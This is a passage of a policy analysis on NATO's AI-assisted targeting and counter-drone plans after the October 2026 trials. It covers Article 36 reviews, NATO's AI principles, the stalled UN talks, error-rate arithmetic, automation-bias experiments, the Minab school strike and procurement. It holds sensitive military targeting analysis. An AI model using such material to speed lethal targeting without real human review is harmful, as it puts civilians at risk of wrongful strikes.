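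Article 36 of the same treaty requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to check whether using it would break the law. An interceptor drone clearly needs such a review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs one, because it is not itself a weapon. The case for reviewing it is strong if staff will normally act on its recommendations.

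Updates make these reviews harder. If engineers retrain a model after the October trials, it may make mistakes that a review of the old version would not cover. Each country is responsible for its own reviews and legal judgements, so allies could reach different conclusions about the same software. A shared record of tests and changes would help all of them.

### NATO's principles and the EU's exemption

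NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

| Principle | What NATO asks for | What it could mean for NGT |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Use in line with national and international law | Lawyers help to set the rules in the software |
| Responsibility and accountability | Care, judgement and clear human responsibility | A named officer answers for each strike |
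| Explainability and traceability | Understandable systems whose sources and methods people can review | The display links each target to the original reports |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, and testing throughout the system's life | A system tested on depots needs new tests for vehicles |
| Governability | Suitable human–machine interaction and a way to switch the system off | Staff can reject a recommendation and keep working without the software |
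| Bias mitigation | Steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data | Testers check whether some kinds of building produce more false alarms |

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI do not include meaningful human control. Governability comes closest, but it requires only "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, and two allies could disagree about what that means. The principles are also policy, so courts cannot enforce them as they could a law.

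The allies agree less than they did in 2021 about what a human must decide. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026) writes that competition with China has led the United States to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and to put more weight on speed. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow the alliance's common principles. NATO already uses an American targeting system, Maven, so European governments may have to write those principles into their contracts.

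EU law does not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act, which places safety and transparency duties on many AI systems, exempts those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same drone-detection software to an army and an airport, the Act can apply to the airport's use but not to the army's. The Act justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that international law is a better framework for regulating military AI.

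### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

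The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". Whether it will be binding remains open until they finish the draft. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the experts will "elaborate" the text.

States disagree partly about whether new law is necessary. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous technologies, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the participating governments replied that the existing rules were not designed for automated decisions. Jurist reported that the Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding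 rules. It would be progress if the experts produced a text by 2028, but states will decide its legal status under the same consensus rule.

Even a strict treaty might not cover NGT. The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so software that recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition. It would stay outside if the officer approved every recommendation without reading it. Rules for decision aids therefore have to deal with the quality of the approval. A draft from the experts' talks in May 2025 made a start by calling for measures to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

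### Why drones are an easier case

Most of the equipment that visitors saw at Ādaži and Sēlija was for stopping drones, which raises fewer legal problems than striking people or buildings. A drone has no crew to kill, and it cannot surrender or be wounded. An armed enemy drone is plainly a military object, and its flight towards a town is evidence of the threat, whereas a warehouse looks much the same whether it contains shells or furniture.

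The Red Cross similarly proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that attack purely military objects, with limits on where, when and for how long they operate. An automatic gun that fires only at Shahed-type drones over an empty range might qualify, but near an airport it would need much closer supervision.

The worst remaining error would be shooting down an aircraft with people in it. A small plane can fly as low and as slowly as a Shahed, and a radar echo does not show whether anyone is on board. The Chicago Convention, the main civil aviation treaty, prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This matters particularly in Latvia, where crews work under peacetime rules and share the sky with civilian traffic.

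Suppose 10,000 civilian flights a month pass within reach of the defences, and the software mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack drone. That is one mistake every ten months, which is far too many if the weapon fires automatically. If an operator checks each target and catches 99% of these mistakes, the defences would be expected to fire on a civilian aircraft about once every 83 years.

The operator can catch a misidentified airliner only by using other information, such as a flight plan, a camera image or a call to air traffic control. An operator who only reads the software's label and agrees with it adds nothing. The check is also weaker on a busy night, when the airliner may be one of 30 contacts on the screen.

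Shooting down a drone also puts friendly aircraft and people under the falling debris at risk. But the most important question is whether the object is an attack drone, and the operator can usually settle that with a better camera and a few phone calls. Whether a building 200 kilometres behind the front is a military target is harder to establish, because it may depend on who has moved in during the past month.

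### Eighteen seconds for each target

NGT's planned list of 1,000 priorities gives an idea of how much work approval would involve. If ten reviewers split 1,000 proposals and had 30 minutes to check them, they would have an average of 18 seconds for each proposal.

Reviewers at the invented headquarters in the previous section spent ten minutes on each proposal. At that pace, ten reviewers would need almost 17 hours to review 1,000 proposals. Finishing in half an hour would take about 333 reviewers, but ACT aims for smaller staffs.

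The average is a little misleading, because some targets need less work than others. If staff verified 900 of the sites before the war and now spend ten seconds checking each for changes, they have 90 seconds for each of the other 100. That is enough time to read a summary and look at a picture, but not to ask another country for a newer picture.

How much harm a short review does depends on how many of the proposals are wrong. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 candidates are real military targets. A classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the real targets, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves out 95% of everything else. It flags:

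500 × 0.95 = 475 real targets

9,500 × 0.05 = 475 false ones

Half of the list is wrong, although the classifier is right about 95% of the candidates. This is because false candidates outnumber real ones by 19 to one, much as birds outnumbered the single drone on a quiet border. If half of the 10,000 candidates were real, 95% of the same classifier's list would be correct. A test on a range with many targets and few civilian buildings can therefore make software look much more accurate than it would be in a city.

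Attacking everything on the first list would be no better than tossing a coin for each entry, which nobody could call doing everything feasible to verify it. Commanders can improve the list by requiring more confidence before the software flags a candidate, but it will then miss more real targets. These are possible results for one classifier at three settings:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real targets flagged | False targets flagged | Share of the list that is real |
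|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 300 | About 10 | 97% |

Choosing between these rows may be the most important human decision. It determines how many real targets to give up to avoid attacking a false one, and it affects every reviewer's work. A commander who is legally responsible for the strikes should make this choice after seeing the error rates. It could easily look like a technical setting and be left to an engineer during installation.

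### Do people follow wrong advice?

Reviewers help only if they reject the false entries. Experiments on automation bias give very different estimates of how often people do that.

The most relevant experiment, by Kahn and colleagues, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

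The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%), but this made almost no difference for the public.

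The difference between the groups is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Cadets also differ from other students in ways that the adjustment may miss. Nobody in the experiment had been awake for 20 hours or expected their answer to lead to a missile being fired.

The study also reports the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of rounds for both groups. That figure probably overstates how much the participants distrusted AI. If about half of the advice was correct, 45% of all rounds would be nearly every round with correct advice, so many of the "rejections" must have come from people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

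The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were doing their own job, although not on real patients.

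In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to kill. When a robot adviser disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, although its advice was random. The participants were not soldiers, and the images gave them little to rely on, so uncertainty may explain much of the effect.

Studies with more realistic conditions tend to find less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice. The radiologists, however, are a reason not to rely on expertise alone.

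If reviewers accepted wrong advice as rarely as the cadets switched to it, about 39 of the 475 false targets would get through. The real number would be higher, because the cadets' figure leaves out cases in which someone had made the same mistake as the software. If reviewers were wrong as often as the inexperienced radiologists, about 381 would get through. Neither task is similar enough to targeting to predict how often NATO's staff would accept false targets.

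Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Planting occasional errors, like the fake weapons shown to airport X-ray screeners, could keep NATO's reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch.

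### AI targeting aids in recent wars

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States used Maven in the war to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. These are two of the tasks that ACT plans for NGT. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

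On the first day, a strike destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian authorities said at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and American officers reportedly created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence.

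An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The role of AI is still in dispute. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and Just Security reports that officials told reporters an AI error was unlikely. By November, O'Connor was citing reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since people may have left the old entry in the database and a fast process may have left no time to question it. The Pentagon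 had not published its investigation's findings by late November.

Minab is strong evidence that human review can fail even when repeated. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of errors. If they work from different information, all three will miss fewer than 1% of errors (0.2³ = 0.008). But if they all trust the same old database, a mistake in it can get past all three, just as drones that a shared radar can't detect get past every layer of weapons.

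The case also supports using AI to check whether intelligence is out of date. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare old and new pictures to notice them. Software can make that comparison for thousands of sites. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. For NGT, a warning that the newest image is seven years old might prevent more harm than a faster ranking.

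Legal responsibility does not depend on whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States had to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school, and that it clearly failed. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that the building was the intended target, but this does not establish that the attackers knew it was a school. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case.

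During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State at Barisha in Syria, an earlier version of Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

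If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was the human judgement about who was in it. More sensitive detection gives commanders more objects to misjudge, especially during a raid that leaves no time to find out more. Shabibi also argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm. That is a fair criticism of people who claim it has, but a rise in deaths after the introduction of AI would not prove that AI had increased harm, since the number and location of strikes also change.

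Israel's Lavender system, which marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters, is the best-known case of hurried review. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person, close to the 18 seconds in the calculation above. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, think this account was probably incorrect and that the errors reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If they are right, the crucial human decision was which row to choose in a table like the one above, and a stricter threshold would have changed more than giving each reviewer more time.

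One American unit's experience shows how much pressure the new tools could put on reviewers. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, the unit using Maven spent about a hundredth as much staff time on each target. Much of the time cut was surely spent on clerical work, but some of it may have allowed a second or third person to notice that something was wrong.

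### Would people do better without AI?

Supporters of these systems reply that people are slow, get tired and also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor reports that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Kahn and colleagues add that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. On their account, the passengers would have survived if the crew had trusted the computer more.

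This is a serious argument, and delay can also harm people if a launcher fires again while staff are still checking it. But *Vincennes* is only one case of people doing worse than a machine, and the Patriot crew's mistake in 2003 is a case of the reverse. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up these errors if it just copies what militaries do now.

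A fair test would give the same cases to different teams, chosen at random. One would work without AI, one with NGT, and one with NGT and a minimum time for each review. The organisers would have to know the right answers and include schools in former barracks, decoys, outdated entries and some deliberately wrong advice. Some sessions should come at the end of a long shift, because the argument is partly about tired staff. The results would include false targets approved, real targets missed and the time taken for each decision.

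Such a test would need about 2,300 cases for each team to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence, and more if the same few people judge all of them. NATO could collect this many over several exercises without firing anything. The October trials have produced no published comparison of this kind.

The organisers should also report the number of mistakes, not only the error rate. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. Whether the extra strikes justify the extra mistakes is a question about the purpose of the war, which neither the software nor the reviewers can answer.

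## What stands between the trials and a working defence?

No publicly announced order is known to have followed the October trials, but only about five weeks had passed by early December, so this is weak evidence about the products. Before a unit can use something that worked at Ādaži, its government has to approve it, find the money, sign a contract, wait for it to be made and train the crew. NATO can speed up parts of this process, but member countries are responsible for most of it. NATO nevertheless aims to have a first working version of a linked drone defence on its eastern border in 2027.

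### The plan for the eastern border

This defence is part of the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), which US Army Europe and Africa developed with NATO's Allied Land Command, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*. The plan has three layers: sensors that watch the border continuously, AI that helps commanders decide faster, and precise strikes from many cheap, expendable platforms. Army Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new eastern flank deterrence* (October 2025) also mentions common launchers and cloud-based coordination.

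At the start of a war, part of the front would become an "autonomous zone" where only uncrewed systems operate. Brigadier Gent of Allied Land Command said machines would take the first losses there instead of soldiers (Ruitenberg, 2026, *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'*). "Autonomous" here means only that no troops are present. Gent said countries still differ on whether autonomous sensors may trigger weapons.

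Nobody can set up such a zone in peacetime, because people live and farm near the Latvian border. But the counter-drone part of EFDI would be useful against stray drones even if no war ever came, which is a good reason to build it first.

Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun of Allied Land Command gave the 2027 date at the LANDEURO conference on 3 December. *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) described the goal as an "initial operational capability". *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) reported that Latvia is one of eight countries in the first group and that developers have completed a milestone for the common platform. Nine NATO members have a land border with Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, so the first group leaves out at least one of them.

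UNITED24 Media's *NATO sets 2026 deadline to make drones core of eastern defense* reported an earlier, more ambitious date. In October 2025, a Romanian general at ACT said NATO planned to integrate drones into its forces on the eastern flank by mid-2026. Giving drones to troops is a smaller task than linking the defences of eight countries, so the earlier date does not prove that EFDI is late.

In military planning, an initial capability usually means that the first units have working equipment, trained crews and enough support to use it. For EFDI, it would probably include some connected sensors in each country, shared warnings and a few crews with interceptors. It need not include the autonomous zone, continuous cover of the border or enough interceptors to counter a mass attack.

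Suppose a country has 400 kilometres of border to protect and each system covers 20 kilometres, so it needs 20 systems. With four, it could reasonably announce an initial capability, although 320 kilometres would still be uncovered. Even 20 would be too few in practice, because if each system works 90% of the time and breakdowns are independent, all 20 work at the same moment only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

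The EU is separately planning an anti-drone network. In October 2025, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) expected it to reach initial capacity by the end of 2026 and to be complete a year later. The two plans cover much of the same border, and the same Latvian soldiers would have to operate any systems they deliver.

### From the range to a unit

Suppose a Latvian battalion wants an interceptor system that did well in a trial. This table lists the real steps, with invented times.

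| Step | Time | Who controls it | How NATO can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 3 months | Company, range and buyer | Shared ranges and test methods |
| Safety and security approval | 4 months | National authorities, plus NATO for its own networks | Test evidence that several countries accept |
| Budget | 6 months | Government and parliament | Very little |
| Tender and contract | 9 months | National buyer | Contracts negotiated in advance |
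| Production | 6 months | Manufacturer | Finding spare factory capacity |
| Training | 2 months | National forces | Places at shared training centres |
| Maintenance | As long as the system is in use | National forces and manufacturer | Joint orders for spare parts |

The approvals cover several risks. Specialists have to decide how to store and transport the warheads, which radio frequencies the crew may use and how to keep the interceptor away from civilian aircraft. Others check the software before it connects to a military network, because one insecure laptop could give an attacker a way in. Lawyers may also have to review the weapon. A NATO test report can save each country from repeating the measurements, but a national authority still has to accept the risk.

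The steps before maintenance take 30 months. If NATO has already tested the system and negotiated the contract, the battalion saves up to 12 months. Training the crew during production saves another two, which leaves at least 16. The budget takes six of those months. A government that misses its annual budget round could lose a year, which would cancel out the time NATO saved.

Drone defences need maintenance from the day the first system arrives. A battalion that spends its whole budget on interceptors and nothing on batteries, spare cameras and software updates may have very few working interceptors a year later.

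### Two years, or three weeks

NATO members agreed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at the Hague summit in June 2025 to speed up buying. NATO says they committed to find, test and adopt new technological products "in general within 24 months", though the time may vary with a product's maturity. UK Defence Journal reported that the old process usually took closer to ten years. An official told the publication that products already on the market could take six to nine months.

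Drone warfare changes faster than either. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said that drone tactics in Ukraine had changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations* (2026). At that pace, they would change 35 to 52 times in two years. But a new tactic does not always make equipment useless. If Russian drones start flying 200 metres higher, a good radar can still detect them. If they switch to another radio frequency, a jammer may need an update that week. A two-year wait is tolerable for a radar but too long for a software update.

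Governments used to agree on detailed requirements before anyone bought a product. For counter-drone equipment, NATO instead described a set of situations and asked companies which of their products suited those situations, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter-drone marketplace*. This avoids months of negotiation over a specification, but it can hide disagreements. Two countries may both want "border protection" but accept very different numbers of false alarms.

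Products that pass agreed tests are to receive a NATO Innovation Badge. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* describes it as a quality mark rather than a formal certification, which would be too slow. The badge applies to the version that NATO tested. If the manufacturer later replaces the camera or retrains the software, the test results may no longer apply. In May, officials were still negotiating how large a change should require a new test. A short standard test after every update, with a full one only after major changes, would be a sensible compromise.

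An official told UK Defence Journal that companies were easy to work with and that NATO's own institutions were the harder part. The alliance's defence planning sets military targets years ahead, which suits tanks better than a product that may be out of date in months. Officials had also not settled two questions that faster testing will not answer: whether local or higher commands should process data on drone incursions, and where NATO's responsibility ends and a country's begins.

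In July 2026, the allies promised to link new trials to "pre-identified contracting pathways", so that companies would know in advance what contract a good result could lead to. The public invitations to the October trials did not describe any such pathway.

### A catalogue with no known orders

The counter-drone marketplace, which NATO opened on 5 November, is meant to provide a working defence. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that it began with 16 solutions from five companies: Alta Ares, Axon, Northrop Grumman, OSL UK and Quantum Systems. The solutions protect a single site, an area up to three kilometres across, a 20-kilometre stretch of border, or a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

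NCIA has signed framework contracts with the companies. These set the terms in advance, and governments then place orders under them. Member countries need no further tender, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026). The contracts last 18 months, and NATO plans regular competitions to bring in newer products. "Procurement in one day" can therefore describe signing an order, but the buyer still has to find the money beforehand and wait for delivery afterwards.

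The catalogue opened six days after FUSE ended, but it did not result from the trials. NCIA had announced the project in October 2025 and issued its *Invitation For Bids* (2026) on 6 February. In May, NATO still planned 18 systems and hoped to have contracts by the summer. It took about 13 months from the announcement to set up one-day purchasing. Alta Ares, which displayed an interceptor at Ādaži, had been competing for a place in the catalogue long before the trials.

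A place in the catalogue also doesn't guarantee a sale. NCIA said that signing the framework contracts "does not include the delivery of any C-UAS capability", as quoted by DSEI, the London arms fair. By 27 November, no government had placed an order through the marketplace, according to Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026), an investors' blog. Three weeks is too short a time to call the marketplace a failure. If there are still no orders after a full annual budget round, it will not have removed whatever is stopping governments from buying.

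NATO has set aside €3.1 million for countries and NATO commands to test the selected products further, or about €194,000 per product. This may pay for a few short leases, which Palestini suggested as a way to try equipment before buying it. The launch announcements did not identify the products, so outsiders cannot compare them with results from Sēlija or elsewhere.

Governments can also buy counter-drone systems in other ways. NATO's support and procurement agency, NSPA, separately signed five framework contracts for them, including one with Defsecintel, whose radar guided Blaze in Latvia (Unmanned Airspace, *NATO procurement agency awards five C-UAS framework contracts*). The US Army's marketplace is much larger, with counter-drone contracts that were worth more than $4 billion by the end of September and could reach $7 billion (Williams 2026, *Army awards counterdrone contracts worth more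 than $4B*). Poland has committed to buying from the marketplace.

A country can also buy a system on its own, and this can be fast, at least once its government has chosen a finished product and has the money. *Netherlands awards counter-drone air protection systems contract to US defense firm Anduril* reports that the Netherlands bought a counter-drone system from the American company and expected a first capability less than a month after signing.

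### Why investors came to FUSE

A start-up with a good prototype needs a factory before it can deliver thousands of interceptors, and a bank may not lend it the money to build one without an order. Investors can provide the money instead. In July, the allies called on banks, pension funds and venture capital funds to invest a significantly larger share of their money in such companies over the next three years.

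Suppose a production line costs €10 million. If a government orders interceptors, the company earns €15 million from them before paying for the line. If no order comes, it earns nothing. To expect to break even, an investor would need to put the chance of an order at 67% or more. If the government guarantees a small purchase that brings in €6 million of the €15 million, the investor needs only a 44% chance of the rest (6 + 9 × 0.44 ≈ 10). The framework contracts guaranteed no purchases. NCIA (2025) wrote that there were "no funds obligated" against them.

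A successful flight at FUSE could still raise an investor's estimate of the product's chances, but it is a risky basis for a decision because it shows only that the product can work. The investor would not know whether any parliament will pay for it.

NATO is also trying to reduce the cost of factory capacity. Its "NATO Engine" platform, which began as a pilot in July, matches companies with manufacturers that have spare capacity and leaves them to agree on a price. A start-up that rents part of a car-parts factory may not need its own production line, although workers there would have to learn to build and test a new product. Handling explosives would need separate facilities and permits.

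### What the allies promised in Ankara

At its July 2026 summit, NATO published two commitments under the name "Drone Edge". The first is that allies are "investing over USD 40 Billion in counter-drone capabilities over the next five years". The second is to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027, though a NATO news item said the allies "aim to" do this, while Secretary General Rutte said they were "committing to" it.

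*The Ankara Summit Declaration* announces more than $50 billion in new procurements of all kinds but does not mention the $40 billion. Adding the two figures could count some counter-drone purchases twice.

NATO has not published enough detail to show how much of the $40 billion is new. It did not separate new money from earlier plans or give amounts for each country. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $8 billion a year, or $250 million a year for each of the 32 allies. Latvia, one of the smallest, had already planned to spend about €200 million on strengthening its air defence in 2026. Not all of that is for stopping drones, but it suggests that allies could meet much of the pledge with money they already planned to spend. European allies and Canada raised their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025, and $8 billion is less than 6% of that increase.

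The $50 billion also calls for caution, because the summit did not necessarily lead to the contracts, though they may be real. According to Istanbul Policy Center's *Assessing Ankara* (2026), companies had reportedly delayed announcing billions of dollars of agreements so they could present them at the summit.

NATO's text does not give the starting number of operators, so the size of the target is unknown. Five times as many would be 1,000 if the starting number were 200, and 10,000 if it were 2,000. NATO also does not specify whether the target is the number of operators in service or the number trained each year. A soldier who can fly a reconnaissance drone may also not be able to stop an enemy one.

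The allies are extending NATO Flight Training Europe, a shared training scheme for aircrews, to drone operators. The scheme has 20 members and 16 centres in eight countries. Instructors may be the scarce resource, since the best ones are often the experienced operators that units least want to lose.

### Why not fill a warehouse?

At the prices reported earlier, the allies could buy several million interceptor drones with $40 billion, but that would be a poor use of the money if Russia changed its drones a year later.

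Suppose a country buys 10,000 interceptors at $5,000 each, for $50 million. Russia then switches to jet-powered drones that the interceptors cannot catch, and most of the stock loses its value. The country could instead buy 2,000 interceptors for $10 million and pay a factory $4 million a year to stay ready to make 1,000 a month. After three years, it has spent $22 million and can put the latest design into production.

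The smaller stock could run out quickly. If 100 drones arrive each day and 60% of interceptors succeed, the defenders use about 167 interceptors a day. The factory replaces 33 of them, so the stock of 2,000 lasts 15 days. The stock of 10,000 would have lasted 60 days even with no factory. A reserve therefore has to last the weeks manufacturers need to expand production, including the time to find motors, batteries and chips that everyone else is also trying to buy.

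Buying two designs reduces the risk only if the same change would not defeat both. Two slow interceptors from rival companies would both fail against the jet. A slow, cheap model and a faster, more expensive one would be a better pair. Replaceable cameras, radios and software also help, because a country can then update old interceptors without scrapping the airframes. Leasing moves the risk of the interceptors becoming outdated to the supplier, who will charge for it.

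### Buy now or agree first?

People who want to buy quickly point out that more drones could arrive before common standards are agreed. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army and allied partners to expand drone and counter-drone marketplaces* reports the US Army's complaint that separate national purchases take years while the threat changes weekly. But a hurried purchase can leave a country with a radar that its neighbours cannot use, and fixing that later may require the manufacturer's permission as well as money.

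The two sides are closer than they sound. The US Army requires every system on its marketplace to meet common data standards, and NSPA's contracts use a common C2 backbone. A message format for counter-drone equipment already exists, so a buyer can insist on that format and on the right to change the software's connections, and leave the rest of the design to the company. Waiting makes more sense for matters that software cannot settle, such as who may fire a weapon in response to a detection by another country's sensor.

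### Start-ups or large contractors?

Small companies can change a product quickly and have fewer old products to protect. Alta Ares, a French company founded in 2024, has six of the 16 places in NATO's catalogue, more than any of its larger competitors. But such a young company has had little time to show that it can supply spare parts for ten years, and if it goes bankrupt, an army may be left with interceptors it cannot get parts for.

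A large contractor is more likely to survive than a small one and already has factories, lawyers and security clearances. Northrop Grumman's command system links the air defences of the three Baltic countries, according to Nexithon Technologies, so adding a sensor to it could be easier than building a new one. The risk is that one company then controls which other products can connect and at what price.

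NATO's July package allows large "systems integrators" to bring smaller firms' tested products into service. This is probably the best arrangement for a network like EFDI, as long as governments own the rules for connecting to it. Governments could also require a small supplier to deposit its designs and source code with a third party, so that another factory can take over if the company fails. Without that requirement, a buyer who had many suppliers to choose from at purchase may have fewer options later.

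### Can Europe do without American AI?

The International Centre for Defence and Security, a research institute in Tallinn, argues in a brief of 24 November that to use military AI without the United States, European allies would need their own advanced models to coordinate weapons, jamming and other actions on land, at sea and in the air. Its two main reasons are American dominance of the field and the shift in American policy away from NATO's shared principles. The centre calls for a complete European AI industry and faster adoption, which is uneven across the continent.

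The dependence is still growing. On the day NATO announced Drone Edge, its agency NCIA signed contracts with the American companies Palantir and Anduril and the French company Athea to modernise air command and control, according to *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*. Palantir also supplies Maven. If Washington restricted these products or a supplier changed its terms during a crisis, European commanders would have little time to find a replacement.

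There is a good case for keeping the American systems. They already exist, and NATO's staff have trained on Maven. A European substitute would take years to build and might be worse, and relying on an unfinished one in a war would mean more mistakes or slower decisions. American forces would also probably fight beside European ones, so a separate system would have to connect to theirs anyway. The U.S. Army argues that its marketplace gives allies direct access to proven equipment and helps manufacturers expand by combining many countries' orders. The official who spoke to UK Defence Journal said American officials have also supported NATO's rapid adoption plan.

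The dependence is more serious for some tasks than for others. An interceptor needs only a small vision program that can recognise a drone in a camera image, and companies in Latvia and France already build such interceptors. Merging thousands of reports into a list of targets takes far more capable models and more computing power. The Tallinn institute's argument is much stronger for NGT than for the drone defences, and Europe could reach EFDI's first counter-drone goal without solving the harder problem of NGT's dependence.

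Replacing Maven by 2027 is unrealistic, but governments can reduce the damage from losing it. They can require suppliers to run the software on servers in Europe, let users export their data in an open format and keep the software working if the connection to the United States fails. They can also practise working without it. Suppose a headquarters handles 25 targets an hour with Maven, and an exercise director switches it off for a day. If the staff still manage ten an hour, they have a usable fallback, while a fall to two would show them before a war how much they depend on Maven.
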